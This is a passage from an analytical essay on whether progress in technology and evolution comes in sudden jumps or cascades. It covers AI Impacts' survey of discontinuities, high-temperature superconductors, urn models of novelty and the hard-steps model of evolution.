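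The fits rule out a constant growth rate for the whole of history. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* says that nobody seems to dispute that growth has been much faster since the Industrial Revolution than before it. Whether growth was already accelerating during the farming era remains an open question.

The difference between Kremer's and Hanson's accounts matters for steady optimisation because they attribute growth differently to search effort and to the yield of that effort. If the number of people measures search effort, effort rose in both accounts. In Kremer's model, each person's contribution to the growth rate stays constant, so rising effort produces the whole acceleration. In Hanson's, population grew about 400-fold during the foraging era while the growth rate stayed the same, so each person's contribution must have fallen about 400-fold. It then rose sharply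 with farming. Hanson's account leaves room for a cascade at each transition, which Kremer's doesn't need, but the early figures that would decide between them are unreliable.

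## Sudden advances in measures of technology

The length of a bridge or the speed of a ship is much easier to check than estimates of ancient populations, which are partly guesswork. Between 2015 and 2020, Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of artificial intelligence, looked for jumps in 38 records of technical performance (37 by another of their counts). They wanted to know whether artificial intelligence was likely to improve abruptly. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) counts ten events that clearly produced, at once, more progress than a century at the earlier rate would have, and 53 whose jumps were smaller or less certain.

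### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as

(new record − old record) / earlier progress per year − years since the old record

The George Washington Bridge in New York is a simple example. Most of the figures here come from *Description vs simulated prediction* (Korzekwa, 2020). The longest suspension span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.77 metres a year. In 1931 the new bridge reached 1,067 metres, an increase of 503 metres. That increase would have taken about 134 years at the earlier rate, but it took two, which put the bridge 132 years ahead of the earlier trend.

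This calculation assumes that spans grew by the same number of metres each year. If they instead grew at a constant rate of about 1.1 per cent a year, the jump shrinks to 54 years. The researchers chose between these two kinds of trend by judging which fitted better, and rarely considered any other. The choice of trend matters most for the *Great Eastern*, an enormous British steamship of the 1850s, which was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size but only 11 to 13 years ahead of a hyperbola, the kind of curve in Kremer's population model.

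The team called a jump "large" if it was worth at least 100 years, and "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new record to fall well outside it. These are the ten events that passed both tests:

| Event | Measure | Size of jump (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | About 8,500 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Ship size | About 400 |
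| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a 140-character message | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a 140-character message | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | 132 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive energy per kilogram | About 7,000 |
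| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon crossing the Atlantic | About 500 |
| The superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |

### Nuclear weapons

Over more than a thousand years, the energy released per kilogram by the most powerful explosives rose from about half to about twice that of TNT. The first nuclear weapons released about 4,500 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. Grace argued in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* (2015) that this jump came mainly from physics. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, with nothing in between, so even an inefficient nuclear bomb would release far more than any chemical explosive.

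Grace also thought a threshold had ruled out weak early nuclear weapons, because a chain reaction needs a critical mass of material. A reader replied that impure plutonium can produce a weak explosion, and that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with the force of only ten tons of TNT. Another commenter answered that even this weapon released far more energy per kilogram than a chemical bomb. The gap between chemical and nuclear energy is therefore a safer explanation for the jump than the threshold.

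Spending also rose enormously. The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb, cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars. Grace's account implies that this money brought the bomb sooner but had little effect on the size of the jump, because even a small research programme running for centuries would have produced nothing for a long time and then a very powerful weapon.

A chain of earlier steps also led to the atomic bomb. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki used plutonium made in reactors, which Fermi's pile had shown to be possible. But none of these steps raised the record for explosive power, so a graph of it would not show them. Effort was not steady either, since the US government began spending heavily within a few years of physicists realising that such a weapon might work.

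### High-temperature superconductors

The discovery of the superconductor YBa₂Cu₃O₇ is the closest of the ten events to a cascade. A superconductor carries electricity without resistance, but only below a certain temperature. The highest such temperature known had risen slowly, from about 4 kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) in 1911 to 23 in 1973, and most theorists thought the limit was about 30. In 1983 Alex Müller and Georg Bednorz, at IBM in Zurich, turned from metal alloys to oxides, most of which do not conduct electricity. In 1986 they found one that superconducted at up to 35 kelvin.

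*Hole-Doped Cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (Chu, Deng and Lv, 2015) describes what happened next from the point of view of Ching-Wu Chu, who led one of the teams. Chu's group squeezed the new material, and its superconducting temperature rose to 40 and then 52 kelvin. Chu reasoned that smaller atoms might have a similar effect without outside pressure, and suggested replacing lanthanum with yttrium. By the end of January 1987, his collaborators had a stable material that superconducted at about 93 kelvin.

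The first discovery led to the second partly by luck. *Ion-size effects on cuprate High Temperature Superconductors* (2013) points out that the yttrium material has a quite different crystal structure from the one Chu's group was trying to modify. Chu's team had also tried to grow pure crystals of the original compound, but gave up after destroying two of its three expensive platinum crucibles. Chu later called the failure a blessing in disguise, because signs of superconductivity at higher temperatures had appeared only in the impure samples.

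Search effort was not steady. According to Chu, interest in finding better superconductors had been dwindling worldwide before 1986. After the Zurich result was confirmed that December, laboratories rushed into the field and Chu's groups worked day and night. The first discovery therefore made the second easier to find (a cascade) and increased the number of people looking (feedback).

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* reports that progress sped up from 0.41 kelvin a year before the jump to 5.7 kelvin a year afterwards. But the later rate seems to depend on hydrogen sulphide, which superconducts at high temperatures only under enormous pressure. At ordinary pressure, the record reached 133 kelvin in 1993 and then stood for more than three decades, although high-temperature superconductors remained a major field of research.

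*Ambient-pressure 151-K superconductivity in HgBa2Ca2Cu3O8+δ via pressure quench* (Deng, Habamahoro and colleagues, 2026) reports a new record of 151 kelvin, reached by compressing the 1993 material, cooling it to 4.2 kelvin and suddenly releasing the pressure. Since 1993 the record has risen by an average of about 0.55 kelvin a year, not much faster than before 1986. More effort may help to explain the rapid gains between 1986 and 1993, but it was not enough to sustain that pace.

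### Thresholds and very large projects

In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across the Atlantic in about 16 hours, at roughly four times the speed of the fastest liner. The Wright brothers' aeroplane of 1903 could reach about 30 miles an hour, close to the speed of the best liners a few years later, but it could fly only hundreds of feet. Aeroplanes gradually gained speed and range over the next 16 years, but this did not affect the record for the fastest Atlantic crossing until one could fly the whole way. The record then jumped because it reflected all the accumulated gains in speed at once.

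The intercontinental missile involved a similar threshold. A ballistic missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must travel at roughly 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. The fastest aircraft in the earlier record flew at 288 knots. Grace notes that anyone following the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump. In both cases, much of the jump came from measuring only journeys that crossed the ocean.

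Other jumps came when someone was willing to build something unusually large. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its cargo holds were never full and it ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun could fire a shell about 25 miles high, but its payload was small, its barrel wore out quickly, and it could hit nothing smaller than a city. It was meant to frighten Parisians. Grace suggests such a gun may have been possible for some time before anybody thought it worth building.

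The *Great Eastern*, another of these projects, laid the second transatlantic telegraph cable in 1866. Grace doubts that one jump led to the other, because other ships had laid the first cable, although the second was about twice as heavy. The jump in 1866 was large mainly because the first cable had been so bad. Korzekwa points out that the second merely performed like a good cable of its time. The first cable took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a message of more than about 1,400 words would have arrived sooner by ship, and it failed after about a month.

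### How often jumps occur

Twelve of the 38 trends (32 per cent) contained at least one large, robust jump. Grace puts the average rate at about 0.1 per cent per trend per year, which would give each trend roughly a one in ten chance of such a jump in a century. These jumps accounted for 14 per cent of the progress in an average trend. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* had described even ten-year jumps as rare on natural and desirable measures. Grace concluded that they were more common than expected, though still not very common.

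These percentages can't be applied to technology in general, because the researchers were looking for jumps. They collected about ninety suggestions by asking on social media, searching for images of steep graphs and offering rewards (between $50 and $500, according to Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*). They then favoured measures that seemed likely to contain a jump and had usable data. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) therefore treats the results as a loose upper bound on how often jumps occur in similar trends.

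There is also some bias in the other direction, because some records cover only short periods and a real jump may not count as robust if the earlier data are poor. The printing press sharply increased the number of books, but the figures before it are a century apart and too uneven to extrapolate with confidence.

The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020) by taking 50 technologies from a general list on Wikipedia. Sempere judged that 19 had undergone a jump, 13 might have, and 18 probably had not. Twelve of the jumps seemed big. If a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter tests, that makes four technologies in 50, which Sempere rounded up to about 10 per cent.

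This is a better starting point for an arbitrary technology, but it relies on one person's judgement after reading mostly encyclopedia articles. AI Impacts had already investigated eight of the 50 technologies and found big jumps in only three, whereas Sempere thought seven of the eight had plausibly made them. If the same proportion of all twelve of Sempere's big jumps were confirmed, there would be about five, again about 10 per cent of the 50.

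Even that may be too high for a narrowly defined technology. A commenter on the post noted that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies, any one of which could account for the jump. Sempere tested this and found that big jumps were equally common in broad and narrow categories, but the comparison is weak because it uses only 50 cases.

### Choosing what to measure

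The same event can look sudden on one measure and ordinary on another. The Eiffel Tower was almost 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but only 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure still standing at the time. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in energy per kilogram, but AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* finds no clear improvement in energy per dollar. In 2014 prices, an additional early bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent, compared with about $10,400 for a ton of TNT. Including development, the first nine bombs averaged about $111,000 per ton.

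Grace suggested in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* (2015) that progress is smoother on measures people care about, because they search hard for improvements and usually find plenty of small ones. Another explanation is that people carry out each project as soon as it becomes barely worthwhile, so no project is a sudden bargain when it is first carried out. Grace thought this didn't fit nuclear weapons, because nobody had considered building them earlier and decided they were too expensive.

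The later results fit the idea that progress is smoother on important measures. The team separated features of products, such as the size of a ship, from measures closer to a product's purpose or value. The 16 trends in product features averaged 4.6 jumps of at least ten years' progress, compared with 0.7 for the other 22. Ratings of chess programs rose so evenly that a program four years ahead of the trend stood out.

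But this is weak evidence that effort makes progress smooth. At least half of the jumps in product features seem to come from ships and tall structures, where overlapping measures can count the same event more than once. A single patron can also set a size record without new technology. Superconducting temperature jumped even though physicists cared about it. In 2020 Grace still listed the effect of effort on jumps as an open question.

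A reader of Sempere's post made the more basic objection that historians can make almost any development look continuous, given enough old documents, hindsight and candidate measures. The reader thought it more useful to ask whether a change was sudden for the people who had to respond to it. For example, large European ships may have developed gradually, but their arrival was sudden for the Aztecs. Sempere replied that the survey had not explained jumps away like this. Sempere had counted radar as a jump because progress was so fast, even though it improved through several versions during the Second World War.

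The objection is right about any measure or period chosen after the fact, whether to remove a jump or to create one. AI Impacts excluded measures chosen to create jumps, giving the example of weekly seltzer deliveries to Grace's street from one particular shop, after Grace's household discovered that the shop was the cheapest. The best protection is to choose the measure before looking at the graph. A test of steady optimisation should use something people were trying to improve throughout the period, since otherwise a jump may only mark when they started trying.

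### Steady improvement and steady effort

Studies of individual technologies over several decades more often find smooth improvement. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) reviews evidence that performance usually improves by a roughly constant percentage each year, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a computer chip. *Data-Driven Investment Decision-Making* (2018) gives rates across technologies from 3.1 to 65 per cent a year, so performance doubles in about 23 years at the slowest rate and about 17 months at the fastest.

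*The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (2009) gives one reason why some technologies improve more smoothly than others. In its model, costs fall more steadily when they are spread evenly over many components than when a few components account for most of the total. If a machine has 100 equally expensive parts, halving the cost of one saves 0.5 per cent of the total. If one part accounts for 80 per cent of the cost, halving it saves 40 per cent. The same proportional saving on a part can therefore cause a small or a large fall in total cost, even if no improvement makes the next one easier.

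The 2020 review also reports that improvement can stay exponential when the number of patents does not grow exponentially, and concludes that the long-term rate does not depend on such measures of effort. This is some evidence that a fairly steady search can produce steady percentage gains. But patents don't record all the attempts behind successful inventions, so they are a poor measure of search effort.

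The records of jumps are even less informative about effort, because they contain no consistent count of researchers, trials or spending before and after each event. The known histories suggest that effort often changed. The Paris Gun, nuclear weapons and the intercontinental missile all came from military programmes, and Alcock and Brown crossed the Atlantic in a modified bomber while competing for a newspaper's cash prize.

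A cascade should bring further improvements after the first, so changes in the pace of progress might be better evidence of one. Progress changed speed sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. But the method helps to produce this pattern. If a record has been rising by one unit a year and starts to rise by 20, the next year's figure counts as a 19-year jump, because the researchers still compare it with the old rate.

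Faster progress after a jump could therefore reflect a cascade, but it could also reflect more funding or a new technology that was already improving faster than the old one. Of the ten events, only the 1987 superconductor has a well-documented link from one record to the next, and in that case the search intensified within weeks.

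## Predicting which steps will open the way to others

The link between the superconductors of 1986 and 1987 is easy to trace in hindsight, but hardly anyone could have predicted it in 1985. Forecasts about cascades may concern whether a burst of improvement will come, when it will come, or which step will start it. A forecaster may do well at one of these and have no idea about the others.

### Whether, when and which

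In the worked example of a cascade, a population waits 100,000 years on average for a hard step and then makes nine easier ones in quick succession. Anyone who knew those odds could be confident that a burst would eventually come, but could not predict when. The wait for a single rare event has a standard deviation as large as its average, and if the hard step has not happened after 100,000 years, the average remaining wait is still 100,000 years.

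The combinatorial models of economic growth explode at a more predictable time because they add up many separate waits. For *n* waits of equal average length,

standard deviation of the total / average total = 1/√*n*

This is 32 per cent for ten waits and 10 per cent for a hundred. But in the combinatorial models every item is equally likely to contribute to a new one, so the models provide no basis for singling out any item beforehand.

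The same division exists in biology. *The Cosmic Zoo* argues that complex life is nearly inevitable, but that nobody can know in advance how a species will acquire a new function, because that depends on which structures its ancestors happened to have and which mutations occurred.

### An urn that fills as people draw from it

The biologist Stuart Kauffman coined the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. Each new thing brings further things within reach, so the adjacent possible grows as people explore it. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, turned this idea into a model they could compare with data.

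Suppose someone draws coloured balls from an urn, one at a time. Each ball goes back with two extra copies of itself. If its colour has never come up before, the person also adds two balls in brand-new colours. The copies represent habit, and the new colours represent the possibilities that a discovery opens. In general, with *ρ* extra copies and *ν* + 1 new colours, the number of different colours drawn after *t* draws grows roughly as

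*t*^(*ν*/*ρ*) when *ν* is smaller than *ρ*, and in proportion to *t* when it is larger

In the example, *ν* is 1 and *ρ* is 2, so a hundred times as many draws yield only about ten times as many colours.

Tria and colleagues found the same kind of slowing growth in the words of texts, the songs people played on a music website, the Wikipedia pages they edited and the tags they attached to files. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) gives an exponent of 0.45 for a large collection of books and 0.78 for a tagging site. A sequence ten times as long therefore contains about 2.8 times as many different words, or six times as many different tags. In an older urn model, where one novelty does not make another more likely, the number of colours grows only with the logarithm of the number of draws, much too slowly to match these data.

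Related events also came in clusters. Tria and colleagues found that people who played a song by one artist tended to play others by the same artist soon afterwards, more often than in randomly shuffled records. This fits the idea that one discovery prompts the next, but an outside trigger such as a concert tour could produce the same clusters. Most of these novelties were also new only to the person who encountered them, so they are weak evidence about inventions that are new to everyone.

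In the urn, effort is steady at one draw per time step, and each novelty makes others possible. Yet the pace of discovery can't keep rising, because a draw can produce at most one new colour. When habit outweighs novelty, new colours appear less and less often. Lasting acceleration therefore requires more than discoveries that make others possible. The urn also gives no way to pick out an important discovery, since every new colour brings in the same number of others. Loreto and colleagues concede that "nobody knows what the adjacent possible space looks like".

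### Steps that seemed to lead nowhere

Some steps that later opened the way to many others had little effect for a very long time. In *The topology of evolutionary novelty and innovation in macroevolution*, the palaeontologist Douglas Erwin separates novelty, the origin of a new feature, from innovation, its later success. He took the distinction from the economist Joseph Schumpeter, who separated inventing something from making it matter in the economy. *Approaches to Macroevolution* uses the term "macroevolutionary lag" for the time between the origin of a group and its diversification or rise to dominance. The fossil record shows a long delay for warm-bloodedness, for example, even though it ought to have been an advantage at once.

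Grasses, one of the biologist Andreas Wagner's examples, evolved more than 65 million years ago, but grasslands came to cover large parts of the world only within about the last 25 million years. An observer 40 million years ago would have had at least 25 million years of evidence that grasses were a minor group of plants.

The delay was much shorter for radar. In 1904 the German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer patented a device that detected ships by the radio waves they reflected, and demonstrated it on the Rhine at Cologne. Navies and shipping companies showed little interest. His receiver could not amplify weak echoes, and radar came into wide use only in the late 1930s, after engineers had developed better electronics for other purposes.

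A forecaster can sometimes work out what a dormant technology lacks. Tria and colleagues mention video sharing, which was impractical when home internet connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. A ten-megabyte clip would have taken more than an hour and a half to download. Anyone who did this sum and followed the growth in connection speeds could have estimated when video sharing would become practical. Hülsmeyer's device lacked a part that did not yet exist in usable form, so a forecaster had no trend to follow.

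The missing piece is usually harder to identify in biology. According to *Evolution of phenotypic disparity in the plant kingdom*, many important features of plants evolved long after the genes involved in building them. Payne and Wagner (2014), in *Latent phenotypes pervade gene regulatory circuits*, examined more than 16 million model circuits of three genes each. Most circuits with a single function could also produce patterns of gene activity that served no purpose at the time but might become useful later. If most circuits have such hidden abilities, finding one is weak evidence that a particular circuit will start a cascade.

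Looking for new opportunities is not enough to predict which steps will open the way to others. *How to Investigate the Origins of Novelty* reports that ecological opportunity, such as an empty habitat, is only weakly associated with the evolution of new specialists. The same feature can also have different consequences in different groups. Many bony fish have a second set of jaws in the throat, which is associated with prolific diversification in some groups but not in others.

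### Working backwards from a success

People usually identify the start of a cascade by tracing a success back through its history. Suppose 1,000 lineages make the same improvement, and only one goes on to make a long series of others. The improvement looks decisive in that lineage's history, but someone who followed all 1,000 from the start would see that no such series came after it in the other 999.

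The problem is worse when the observers exist only because the steps succeeded. Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, calculated how well different rates of evolution would explain the dates of four transitions on Earth, from the origin of life to intelligence. They allowed for the fact that nobody could examine the dates unless all four had happened in time. With that correction, the dates remain compatible with steps of any difficulty. The fact that all the steps happened therefore can't show that they were likely to happen.

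The fact that an outcome has happened only once doesn't show that it was unlikely. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that intelligence must be improbable because only one of about 50 billion species on earth had evolved it. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that many unlikely routes can together make a result likely. If there are 1,000 independent routes, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the probability that at least one succeeds is 63 per cent. A forecaster could then reasonably expect success but would have almost no chance of predicting which route would succeed.

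The best remedy is to compare successes with failures. The citrate replays allowed this comparison because they restarted the same population many times, and most restarts never produced the trait.

### Hard steps before a deadline

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter proposed that human evolution had depended on a few steps that were very unlikely to happen in the time available. In *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007), he defined a hard step as one that was unlikely to happen in the time allowed.

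*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) gives a more detailed version of the calculation behind Yudkowsky's lockpickers, whose rare successes are evenly spaced on average. In Hanson's example, someone has one hour to open five locks in order by trial and error, and each lock has one more dial than the last.

| Lock | Usual time to open (minutes) | Average time when all five open within the hour (minutes) |
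|---|---|---|
| 1 dial | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 dials | 6 | 4.5 |
| 3 dials | 60 | 12 |
| 4 dials | 600 | 14 |
| 5 dials | 6,000 | 14 |
| Time left over | – | 14 |

The spacing is even because a lock that usually takes 100 hours is almost as likely to open in the last minute of the hour as in the first. A lock that takes 1,000 hours has a tenth of that chance in every minute. This constant factor makes success rarer, but it cancels when we look only at successes. The moments at which *n* hard steps succeed are then spread like *n* points dropped at random on a line, so

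average time for each hard step = *T* / (*n* + 1)

where *T* is the time available and the extra 1 allows for the time left over. Difficulty affects only the chance of success, which is roughly

*T*^*n* / (*n*! × *a*₁ × *a*₂ × … × *aₙ*)

Here each *a* is the time one step normally takes. If two steps normally take 10 and 100 hours, about one attempt in 2,000 completes both within an hour. In those attempts, each step takes 20 minutes on average.

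Cancer researchers use the same model and can test it on many cases. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) notes that a human cancer typically needs six or seven unlikely mutations in one cell. If it needs six, the chance of having had the disease by a given age rises with the sixth power of age as long as that chance is small, so doubling the age multiplies it by 64. Researchers can therefore predict how cancer rates rise with age without knowing which of some 30 trillion cells will turn cancerous.

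Hard steps are a poor explanation for a burst because they rarely come close together. Suppose five hard steps occur over five billion years. The chance that a particular pair of neighbouring steps falls within two million years is about 1 in 500, and the chance that three particular consecutive steps do is about 1 in 600,000. Steps that normally take ten million years each count as easy by Carter's definition, but three of them would normally take 30 million years, which is also too long to explain a two-million-year burst. A burst is more likely to consist of steps that were easy for their time, perhaps with one hard step at the beginning, as in Yudkowsky's cascade.

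However, the steps are evenly spaced only on average. In *The Great Filter*, Hanson calculates that the standard deviation of each gap is at least 76 per cent of its average length, so a single history can look quite uneven. This variation also makes the steps hard to count. The formula above gives about four hard steps so far if we use the 1.1 billion years that complex life has left on earth, but about 12 if we use the roughly 400 million years that life took to appear. Watson (2008) gives four as a best guess.

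Hard steps can also cluster if something leaves much less time to make them. Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall (2022), in *Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions*, added disasters that undo earlier steps. In one version of their model, each of six steps would normally take 1,000 times the habitable life of the planet, and disasters keep wiping out life until it has passed the first two. Life succeeds only if it makes those two steps in quick succession between disasters. If more complex life is more vulnerable, successive steps come faster and faster. Evolutionary dead ends have a similar effect, because a lineage has to make the next step before it gets stuck. A burst of hard steps is therefore possible, but anyone proposing one should have separate evidence of the disasters or dead ends.

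### Were the steps hard at all?

Carter saw no connection between the pace of evolution and the lifetime of a star, yet humans appeared late in the earth's habitable life. He inferred hard steps from this coincidence. If intelligence normally evolved quickly, he reasoned, we should find ourselves on a younger planet. If it normally takes far longer than a star lasts, it will tend to appear late on the few planets where it does evolve.

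*A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that conditions on earth may have delayed the evolution of intelligent life. Complex cells and animals need oxygen, which did not persist in the atmosphere until about half of the earth's history had passed. People need more than half of today's level, and the air did not reliably hold that much until about 400 million years ago, after 91 per cent of the earth's history. On this view, each step may have been fairly easy once conditions allowed it. An environmental change could then make several steps possible at once, and the resulting burst would have an outside cause.

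The main evidence that certain steps were hard is that each seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues give other explanations for this. The first lineage to make a step may have taken all the available space, or changed the environment so that no other lineage could follow. Other lineages may also have made the same step and died out without leaving a trace. The ancestors of plants and algae acquired their photosynthetic structures from bacteria more than a billion years ago, and biologists long treated this as a unique event, until they recognised that an amoeba, *Paulinella*, had done much the same thing 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, against more than 500,000 species of land plants. If photosynthetic *Paulinella* had died out a billion years ago, nobody would know that the step had happened twice.

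Mills and colleagues do not claim to have disproved the hard-steps model. Their five main candidates, from the origin of life to *Homo sapiens*, are spaced fairly evenly, as the model predicts. Oxygen also explains why humans could not have appeared much more than 400 million years ago, but not most of the delay since then. Their criticism weakens the evidence for particular hard steps more than it weakens the mathematics, because if a changing environment set the dates, even spacing is not evidence of how difficult the steps were.

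In *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026) argue that the genetic code and symbolic language were hard steps because each required both a code and something to interpret it, and neither is any use without the other. For example, the cell's machinery for reading genes is itself built from instructions in the genes. They are trying to recognise a difficult and far-reaching step from its structure instead of its consequences, as the third kind of forecast requires. But they present their argument as a conjecture, and both examples were already famous for what followed them.

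### Outcomes that recur

Forecasts are better supported when the same thing has happened independently many times. Image-forming eyes evolved perhaps 40 times, and people in at least seven places took up farming. It is reasonable to expect these outcomes again under similar conditions, though how and when they would happen may remain uncertain.

Some routes also recur in bacteria. *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism* describes five populations that have received no new food since July 2015 and survive on the remains of dead cells. After six years, about 88 per cent of the mutations in cells with normal mutation rates fell in 265 places that had mutated in at least two populations and that together make up less than 6 per cent of the genome.

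The researchers also found 351 pairs of places where mutations tended to occur together. In 294 of these pairs, one mutation always came first, which suggests that it made the other beneficial. These ordered pairs are close to a map of small cascades. But the researchers found the order by searching data they already had, so they would have to predict it in new populations to confirm it.

Predicting which genes will change does not necessarily predict how much a population's fitness will increase. Plucain, Suau and colleagues (2016), in *Contrasting effects of historical contingency on phenotypic and genomic trajectories*, kept 16 populations of *E. coli* in four different environments for 1,000 generations, then moved them all to the same new environment for another 1,000. The populations' final fitness depended on their first environment, but there was no sign that it affected which genes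 mutated in the second stage. The genetic result is tentative because it comes from only 31 new mutations.

### Forecasting improvement from patents

For technology, the best-developed forecasts are of how fast technologies improve. In 2020 Giorgio Triulzi, Jeff Alstott and Christopher Magee studied 30 technologies whose performance other researchers had already measured over time. Patents cite earlier patents, and the team calculated how central each patent was in this network, meaning how often it lay on the chains of citations that connect older patents to newer ones. They corrected for differences that would arise by chance, such as those that arise because older patents have had longer to collect citations.

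Technologies whose patents were more central improved faster. Centrality also helped to predict the improvement rates of technologies not used to fit the model. A plausible reason is that a field with central patents draws on advances in many other fields and gains whenever one of them improves, which resembles a cascade spread across a whole economy.

*Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* later extended the method to 1,757 technologies, covering about 97 per cent of US patents. Its estimates range from about 2 per cent a year for mechanical hair removal and skin treatment to almost 230 per cent for a group of online information systems. The fastest rates researchers have measured directly are around 65 per cent, so the highest estimates are extrapolations.

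The method separates fast technologies from slow ones better than it predicts exact rates, and errors in the predicted rate compound. Over 20 years, a technology that improves by 20 per cent a year becomes 38 times better, and one that improves by 30 per cent a year becomes 190 times better. The method also assumes that each technology keeps a roughly constant rate, so it can't forecast a jump, and it can't be used to assess an idea before anyone has patented it. In 1985 researchers might have used it to estimate how fast existing superconductors would improve, but it could not have pointed them to oxides.

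### Testing a claimed cascade in advance

A good test would begin with a list of candidate steps, drawn up before anyone knows what they will lead to. Suppose forecasters take 50 new laboratory techniques and choose the five they expect to lead to the most further techniques within ten years. They also record which later techniques each choice ought to make easier and how they will judge whether one technique depended on another. After ten years, judges who don't know the forecasts identify the five techniques that had the most successors. Random guessing would get three or more of the five right only about once in 200 attempts.

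The forecasters would have to count trials as well as discoveries, because a technique that starts a cascade should increase the number of discoveries per trial, and only for problems to which it is relevant. They would also need a fixed deadline, even though they would then count dormant innovations as failures, because without one they could defend any wrong choice by saying that its time had not yet come.

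Bacteria allow a stricter test, because experimenters can add the supposed first step. They could take one of the 294 ordered pairs, put the earlier mutation into half of a new set of populations, and leave the other half unchanged. If the pair is a real cascade, the later mutation should spread sooner and more often in the altered populations, even though both groups have the same population size and mutation rate.
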